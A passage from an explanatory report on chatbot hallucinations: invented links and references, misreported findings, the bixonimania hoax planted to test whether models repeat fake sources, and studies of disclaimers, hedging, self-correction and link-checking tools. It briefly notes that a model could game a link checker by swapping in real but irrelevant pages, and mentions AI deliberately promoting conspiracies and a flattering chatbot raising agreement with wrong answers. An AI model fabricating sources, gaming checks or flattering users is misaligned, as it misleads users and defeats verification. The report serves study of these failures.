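The result may not carry over to research papers. The best models almost never invented a section even without searching, and a country's statutes are a much smaller and tidier collection than the scientific literature.

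Links are less reliable. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten systems, none of them from the latest generation, gave in their answers. They classed a link as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had never saved a copy. Between 3.0% and 13.3% of links met this definition, depending on the system. (They describe their rates as lower bounds, but a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would also count as invented.)

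"Deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for chatbots with ordinary web search. That difference comes entirely from one product. Google's agent invented 13.3% and OpenAI's only 3.5%. Google's also gave far more links, so the gap per report was wider still:

Google's agent: 113.1 links × 0.133 = 15 invented links

OpenAI's agent: 41.2 links × 0.035 = 1.4 invented links

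Rao and colleagues suspect that agents sometimes combine parts of the web addresses they have found into a plausible new one, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited. They couldn't inspect either system to check.

### Real papers with invented findings

In April 2026 Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper about using poetry to discuss environmental change. Claude gave the wrong year and said the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth had written the paper with Kirsten Jack and knew that it contained no such finding. They had run poetry workshops with two community groups and analysed the poems, but had not measured memory.

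Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, points out that the precise figure made the sentence seem checked, and that no one else could have spotted the error from the summary. Looking up the reference would not have helped either, because the paper was real but misreported.

Illingworth used to receive references to works that did not exist, but writes that this has "pretty much stopped". The usual problem now is a summary that claims more than its source, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause. This is one person's experience, but Illingworth also cites a 2025 study that compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the texts. Newer models were generally worse, although Claude models stayed close to the originals.

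It is unclear whether chatbots misreport sources more often than they used to. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of every 100 references were once fabricated and another 10 were real but misreported. If web search cuts the fabricated ones to 2 and the misreported ones stay at 10, misreported sources rise from a third of the bad references to five sixths. Users would notice a shift like the one Illingworth describes. To find out whether misreporting has increased, researchers would need to give old and new models the same papers and compare their summaries with the texts.

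### A count across 111 million references

The rate of invented references in chatbot answers doesn't show how many end up in papers, because authors may catch them first. To estimate that number, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers were preprints, which authors post online before peer review.

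They searched for each title in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. Many of the others were not academic works, or had titles that the software had extracted badly. A language model filtered out the non-academic items, and after another search with cleaner titles, 1.54% were still missing. The researchers looked for those in Google Scholar and labeled the ones they still couldn't find "unmatched".

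An unmatched reference may be perfectly real, for example if it appeared in a journal that no database covers. But such cases also existed before chatbots, and the unmatched share stayed fairly stable until late 2022. The researchers therefore treated the earlier share as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. If 1.0% of a million references were unmatched before chatbots and 1.3% of a million are unmatched now, the estimate is

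13,000 − 10,000 = 3,000 invented references

The method gives a total without identifying which 3,000 they are. These were the estimates for August 2025:

| Collection | Share of references invented | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing preprints) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 1.91% | 767 |
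| PubMed Central (peer-reviewed biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Almost two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, so unreviewed preprints are not the main source.

The main weakness of the method is that it also counts as hallucination anything else that made references harder to match after 2022. For instance, databases take time to list new works, and recent papers cite more of them. But papers whose abstracts showed stronger signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references, as one would expect if chatbots were responsible. The estimate also leaves out invented references the authors caught and real ones they misreported.

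### A few in many papers

The invented references were mostly spread thinly across many papers rather than concentrated in a few worthless ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1. Zhao and colleagues think authors accept a chatbot's mixture of real and invented suggestions without checking each one. The thin spread makes the problem harder to notice, because a reader who checks three references in such a paper will probably find all three exist.

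A stricter count gives lower figures. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers found at least one fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026. Topaz's team, which carried out the audit, says the references it flagged had nonexistent titles and identifiers that led to unrelated papers. This test would miss an invented reference that had no identifier. At NeurIPS, the AI conference whose invented references Ansari classified, 53 of the 4,841 accepted papers (about one in 91) contained fabricated citations, according to *HALLMARK* (2026).

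Papers with invented references tended to have a last-named author who had published much less before 2023 than the last-named author on similar papers. Newcomers may rely on chatbots more, and they know the literature less well, so they are less likely to suspect a false title. When the invented references named identifiable scientists, those scientists had 68.8% more publications than scientists named in comparable real references. This fits the finding by Lindsey and colleagues that a familiar name can make a model answer when it should decline.

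Peer review removed few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Rates were markedly lower in the top tenth of biomedical journals and markedly higher in the bottom tenth, but did not vary consistently with a journal's standing in between.

Invented sources have also reached courts, governments and university administrations. Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2026 news report, published nearly three years after Mata v. Avianca, in which a leading law firm blamed AI hallucinations for errors in a court filing. They also cite coverage of fake citations in a US government report on children's health, and of a University of Hong Kong professor who resigned as associate dean after a scandal over AI-generated references.

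Zhao and colleagues expect such errors to be more common outside science, where there is often no index of sources to search. That is plausible for policy reports but less obvious for court filings, because the opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up every case, as Avianca's lawyers did.

### When a search finds the invented source

Someone who doubts a reference will usually search for its title, but an invented work can have an entry in Google Scholar if other papers have cited it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries. Their method accepts a title as real if several papers cite it consistently, so it would miss the invented works that are cited most widely.

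A search result is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, but how much weaker depends on where the reader got the reference. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a search engine lists 95 of every 100 real works, and that the reader starts out undecided. For references that come straight from a chatbot, perhaps 5 of every 100 invented ones already have an entry. Finding an entry then multiplies the odds that the work is real by

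95 ÷ 5 = 19

which raises the reader's confidence from 50% to 95%. For references copied from published papers, the papers themselves may have created the entries, so perhaps 60 of every 100 invented ones are listed. Finding an entry then multiplies the odds by only

95 ÷ 60 = 1.6

and confidence rises to about 61%. A reader who treats the second result like the first will end up far too sure, despite having made an effort to check.

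There is some evidence that chatbots working from memory seldom repeat one another's invented references. Topaz and colleagues gave models the 50 passages that had carried a fabricated reference in print. The models' answers bore little resemblance to the printed fabrications, and only 0.1% shared an identifier with them. So an invented reference probably spreads mainly when people copy it, or when a chatbot with web search finds it in another paper. In either case, the journal's own contents page remains a better check than a search engine.

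### Bixonimania

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania to show her students how false information gets into language models. They described the condition, in which too much blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink, in two blog posts and two preprints. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she created a fake university and a fake researcher because she expected models to give such sources more weight.

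She also planted clues that any reader should have caught. By her account, the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "the Lying Loser". One of the preprints, *Bixonimania* (2024), states that the researchers recruited "fifty made-up individuals", and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for funding and "its work in advanced trickery". A specialist should also have noticed that the "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which run from green to red, and that the participants have skin types Q and Z on a scale that goes from I to VI.

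The abstract, however, describes a randomized trial with a control group and statistically significant results, and contains none of the jokes about funding or made-up people. The reference list includes three earlier articles with "bixonimania" in their titles, two of them dated 2023, before the team began publicising the disease. A reader who skimmed the list could have concluded that other researchers were already studying it.

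Chatbots soon repeated the story. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports answers from April 2024 that *Nature* had collected. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

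When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania, the invented disease, only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses. A user in that position would be unusually easy to convince, because the obvious explanations had failed and the new one matched what they already suspected.

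The chatbots were repeating something that people had written, so this was not hallucination in the sense used for Kubacka's electromagnon. They probably found it through web search rather than in training, because developers usually need months to turn newly collected text into a finished model, and these answers appeared soon after the first posts. If so, web search led the chatbots to a source that somebody else had invented.

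In November 2024, a medical journal published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 real patients with dark circles around their eyes. Its discussion section described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and said research on the mechanism was under way. Osmanovic Thunström says this citation made chatbots more inclined to treat the disease as real, although she gives no measurements from before and after it.

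The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the article 16 months later. Its notice, *Retraction* (2026), gives the reason as three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and says that the authors disagreed with the decision. In April 2026 the preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* as fabricated.

Neither the interview nor Smithsonian's article mentions a patient who believed they had bixonimania, so the best evidence that the invention misled anyone is the paper in *Cureus*. The researchers who wrote it may have learned of the disease through a chatbot or an ordinary search, or copied the reference from somewhere else. In any case, they could have found the preprint by looking it up, but they would have had to read as far as the description of the participants to discover that the disease was invented.

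## What has been tried: warnings, checks and changes to the models

Companies print warnings beneath their chatbots. Users can ignore these as easily as the jokes in the bixonimania preprint, although the warnings are easier to find.

### Warnings beneath the chat

In an experiment published in 2026, researchers asked 508 people in Germany to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen with nanoparticles. Everyone read the same conversation between a user and a chatbot called ChatAI. Some people, chosen at random, also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be unreliable. All the participants then rated how trustworthy and objective the chatbot was, and how credible its information was.

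The disclaimer had no significant effect on trustworthiness or credibility, with standardised effects of about 0.14 and 0.12, both below what researchers usually call small. The disclaimer lowered perceived objectivity by about 0.2, but the researchers had decided in advance that anything under 0.3 would be too small to matter. Inattention may be one reason, since 55% of participants failed a question about whether they had been told anything about ChatAI's data sources, but excluding them changed the results little. Participants' existing opinions of chatbots predicted their ratings far better than the disclaimer did.

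ChatAI's information was correct, so the experiment can't show whether a disclaimer helps people reject a falsehood. If the disclaimer had worked, participants would have trusted good advice less. A general disclaimer always has this drawback, because it appears beside true and false answers alike and doesn't help the user tell them apart. The researchers suggest testing warnings about specific statements instead.

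### Answers that express doubt

A chatbot can warn users about a single answer by hedging it. In a 2024 experiment with medical questions, people agreed with an AI system less often, and got more questions right, when its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, note that people who had the AI's help in that experiment were still less accurate overall than those who had none.

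Hedging can also weaken belief in correct answers, as it did in Wu and colleagues' experiment, so its benefit depends on which answers a chatbot hedges. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and that readers accept 90% of its plain answers and 60% of its hedged ones. Hedging every answer would reduce the wrong answers readers accept from 18 to 12, but it would also reduce the correct answers they accept from 72 to 48. Hedging only the wrong answers would achieve the same reduction in wrong answers accepted while leaving the correct ones at 72.

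| Answers that the chatbot hedges | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 72 |
| 20 chosen at random | 16.8 | 67.2 |
| 15 wrong ones and 5 right ones | 13.5 | 70.5 |

When a chatbot hedges at random, readers give up four right answers for every wrong one they avoid. If it hedges more on answers that are likely to be wrong, they avoid three wrong answers for every right one they give up. Developers can encourage this more selective hedging through training, for example by penalising wrong guesses in grading.

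Neither experiment combined a hedge with an invented reference. Adding an author, a year and a journal to a sentence that begins "I'm not sure, but" might make it sound more reliable and remove much of the hedge's effect.

### Chatbots that correct themselves

A chatbot might also withdraw a false statement later in the conversation. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat for about 15 minutes with a sociable chatbot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew made a false claim about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants got a correction from Drew, from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a webpage.

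All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim, and Sen and Lee found no significant difference between them. With only 40 people in each group, they could have missed a modest one. Opinions of Drew did differ:

| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness (1 to 7) | Drew's expertise (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Webpage | 4.76 | 4.78 |

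These gaps are standardised effects of about 0.6, which is more than medium. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction repairs an error without damaging the chatbot's credibility. But Drew made a mistake in every group, so they can't tell whether self-correction preserved trust, restored it or raised it above its normal level. People whose correction came from Drew also spent more of the session talking to Drew, which could have improved their opinion by itself.

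Keeping users' trust may also not be a good outcome. One participant wrote, "I didn't lose any trust in Drew", shortly after Drew had misinformed them. That trust is justified only if Drew reliably corrects its errors. It did so in the experiment because the researchers knew which claim was false and had planned the correction. Without a planned correction, a real chatbot may leave an error standing or apologise for something true, and users who admire its honesty cannot tell which has happened.

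People who felt a stronger social connection with Drew changed their beliefs more when Drew delivered the correction, but not when it came from elsewhere. The same connection might make a friendly chatbot's original error more convincing, though the experiment did not test this.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), corrective conversations reversed the effects of deliberate deception, and a truth constraint prevented much of the harm. But both required instructions from the researchers.

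### A button for checking

Other researchers have given users a way to check an answer. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 American adults that they were testing a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave them false information, including a claim, reported by McVerry, that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions. One had no means of checking, one had only a cue, one had an optional button for checking the information, and one required participants to click the button before continuing. McVerry describes the cue as a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian news report, describes it as a checking button that did not work. In both accounts, the cue alone did not reduce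 trust.

Some participants also got a more conversational assistant, which greeted them, made small talk, referred back to earlier details and displayed its replies letter by letter. They trusted it more, apparently because it seemed less mechanical, but according to Век, they did not consider it more accurate or objective. Yazan and colleagues found a similar effect with a chatbot that used emojis and exclaimed "Amazing question!" Compared with a neutral chatbot, it roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer, although their accuracy was not significantly lower.

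Trust in Liao and Sundar's assistant fell only among people who clicked to check. When clicking was optional, 61 of 122 people did so.

### How far self-selection explains the result

People who choose to click the button may already be more sceptical than people who don't. For example, suppose half of the participants would rate a false claim 3 out of 7 for credibility without a button, and the other half would rate it 5. If only the first half click, and the check changes nobody's rating, those who clicked will still average two points lower than the others. The average for the whole group will be 4, the same as for a group that never saw a button.

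The required check avoids this problem because people were randomly assigned to it. If trust was lower in that group than in the group without a button, self-selection cannot be the reason. McVerry reports lower trust among people who clicked either kind of button, so self-selection probably doesn't explain the whole result, though it could exaggerate the gap between people who clicked the optional button and those who skipped it.

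An optional button also helps only the people who press it, and those who skip it may be the ones who need it most. If a check lowers a user's rating of a false claim by one point but only half of users run it, the average rating falls by half a point.

Because the information in this experiment was always false, the results can't show how a check affects trust in true information. Participants may also have accepted the checking tool's output without question. If so, a faulty tool could mislead them as easily as the assistant had.

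### Who checks, and which answers

Yazan and colleagues recorded what people did when they could check a chatbot's answers any way they liked. They showed each of 199 participants answers to six factual questions of a kind that chatbots often get wrong. Three of the answers were correct and three were wrong. One question was which global investment firm had recently committed to a $5 billion fund for India in 2025. None had, but the chatbot's wrong answer was BlackRock. Participants could click a button to open a Google search, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

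Most participants either visited a website that was not an AI tool for all six questions (82 people) or never did (63). People were no more likely to visit one when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Those who generally trusted chatbots checked less. This supports the suspicion that people who click a checking button differ from those who don't, though the researchers measured trust after the task, when a bad experience could already have lowered it.

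Visiting more ordinary websites was not associated with greater accuracy. The study's design probably contributed to this. The researchers had chosen the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so someone who searched could easily find the same error and take it for confirmation.

Participants who consulted a second AI tool were more accurate overall. This association was statistically significant when the first chatbot was right but not when it was wrong, so a second AI tool may have been more useful for confirming correct answers than for exposing false ones.

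Outside experiments, people seem to check less. Yun and Bickmore's survey in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) included 63 people who had used a chatbot for health information. Only 12 had cross-checked what it told them, while 30 had followed its advice. Both rates were lower than for information from search engines or health websites. The sample is small, and people may misremember what they did. But participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment had unusually good reasons to check, since they earned a bonus for each correct answer and knew that an extension was recording their visits.

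In October 2026, the consulting firm Analysis Group (2026) announced a review, written partly by its own staff, of research on hallucinated advice. According to the review, researchers often fail to distinguish between scepticism, verification and reliance. Someone can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still rely on it, as Steven Schwartz did with *Varghese*. A measure that makes people more sceptical, or gets them to check, may therefore not stop them from using a false answer.

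### Software that checks the links

If many users won't check references, software can do some of the checking before they see the answer. Rao and colleagues gave three models with web search a program called urlhealth, which tests the web addresses in an answer. The program requests each page and labels the link as live if the page is there. If the website replies that no such page exists, the program looks for a copy in the Wayback Machine. It labels the link as dead if it finds a copy and as probably invented if it doesn't. All other results, such as a website that blocks automated visitors, count as unknown.

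The model receives these labels, corrects its links and tests the new ones, for several rounds if necessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took about four rounds on average, GPT-5.1 two and a half, and Gemini 2.5 Pro one and a half. The researchers compared the share of broken links, whether dead or probably invented, on the same 435 questions:

| Model | Broken links without the program | Broken links with the program |
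|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The improvement is large, but the final figures are probably too low because they leave out the unknown links. These made up between 10% and 20% of the total, depending on the model. When the researchers opened 600 unknown links in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that rate applies to GPT-5.1, whose unknown links made up 19.7% of the total, they conceal roughly another

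0.197 × 0.11 = 2.2%

of broken links. (The paper's more detailed breakdown also gives GPT-5.1 a higher rate of known broken links, 2.4%, perhaps because it counts every link the model proposed along the way.)

The program also depends on the model acting on its results. In preliminary tests, GPT-5-nano, a small model, ran the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged. After as many as 14 rounds, 7.5% of the model's links were still not live. Rao and colleagues did not test the correction process on deep research agents, although Google's agent had invented the largest share of links in their main comparison.

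### What a working link leaves open

The program checks whether a page exists but doesn't read it. A model could pass the check by replacing an invented address with that of a real page on a similar subject. The answer would then have fewer broken links but no better support, and a user who clicked a link would be less likely to notice a problem.

Studies that measure support can make the opposite omission and consider only pages that open. If one link in ten is invented, and 90% of the working links support their sentences, the share of all links that support their sentences is

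0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

Rao and colleagues mention a program that judges whether a source supports a claim. It is right 84% of the time and works only if it has access to the source. Such a program can help readers decide which citations to check first, but they still have to check the important ones themselves.

### One claim, checked by a reader

Suppose a chatbot makes the claim about ginger and chemotherapy and cites a 2019 trial in a cancer journal. The claim comes from Liao and Sundar's experiment, but the citation and the findings below are invented.

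| Step | Result in this example | What the step catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the title outside the chat | An article with that title appears | Fabricated references that nobody has repeated | Fabricated references that other papers have copied |
| Find the article on the journal's own website | The authors, year and pages match | Copied fabrications and identifiers that lead elsewhere | Real articles that don't support the claim |
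| Read the relevant passage and the methods | The trial gave ginger to chemotherapy patients to reduce nausea | Misreported sources and exaggerated findings | Mistakes or fraud in the article itself |
| Look for independent evidence | Reviews of cancer treatment don't recommend ginger as a replacement for chemotherapy | Unusual results, hoaxes and outdated findings | Errors that all the sources share |

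The claim fails at the third step. A reader who stopped after the second step would have confirmed that the trial was real, and might trust the false claim more. Reading only the abstract may not be enough either, since the bixonimania abstract contained none of the jokes.

At the fourth step, the reader has to check whether the other sources are independent. Ten websites that repeat the same press release add almost nothing to the evidence from one. A later paper that cites an earlier one may have only copied its conclusion, as the *Cureus* article did with bixonimania. For an obscure claim, the reader may find no independent evidence, which leaves the claim unconfirmed but doesn't show that it is false.

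These steps resemble SIFT, a routine for judging web pages that the digital literacy specialist Mike Caulfield developed. SIFT stands for stop, investigate the source, find better coverage and trace claims to their original context. Asking the chatbot follow-up questions, such as what evidence there is against the claim, can help if it searches the web and the reader opens the pages it finds. Without a search, the model may invent more evidence, as Bard did when John West asked it to support its claims about *Kitzmiller*.

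In Yazan and colleagues' experiment with a chatbot that could search the web, people who sent more messages were slightly more accurate overall, but the association was not statistically significant when the chatbot's first answer was wrong. The researchers did not assign follow-up questions at random, so the people who asked them may have been more careful in other ways.

### Whether AI literacy protects people

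Many proposals for reducing the harm rely on teaching people how chatbots work and where they fail, but there is good reason to doubt that this is enough. Scientific American reports that the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer whose briefs cited cases that did not exist. After learning that one of his precedents was invented, he had promised that it would not happen again, but he then cited, in one justice's words, "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence".

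Practice with a helpful chatbot may not build lasting skill either. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people judged over a month whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. Discussing them with an AI improved accuracy by 21% on average during the sessions. By the fourth week, accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15.3%. People may come to depend on the AI instead of learning to judge for themselves, although boredom could also have lowered their scores. The study also tested help from a chatbot, not a course about how chatbots fail.

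Knowing that chatbots make mistakes is also not enough to identify a mistake in a particular answer. A person who knows that one reference in ten is false still has to find out which one. In Yazan and colleagues' data, people with higher chatbot literacy were not significantly more likely to consult other sources.

But in the same data, people with higher literacy were more likely to choose the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. An increase of one standard deviation in literacy multiplied the odds by about 1.5, which would raise a 30% chance of answering correctly to about 39%. When the chatbot was right, literacy made no significant difference. People with more general trust in chatbots did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. More literate users therefore seem to have been better at recognising false answers, without distrusting true ones as well.

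This evidence is only a correlation. Yazan and colleagues measured literacy after the task by asking people how familiar they were with seven items related to AI. People who rate themselves highly may also have more general knowledge or spend more time online. A better test would randomly assign some people to a course, then give everyone a mixture of true and false answers several weeks later.

The content of such a course probably matters too. Explaining how a model predicts words gives a lawyer a reason to be careful, but looking up every case in a legal database requires no knowledge of language models. A course can teach that habit, and a court or a journal can require it even of people who haven't taken a course.
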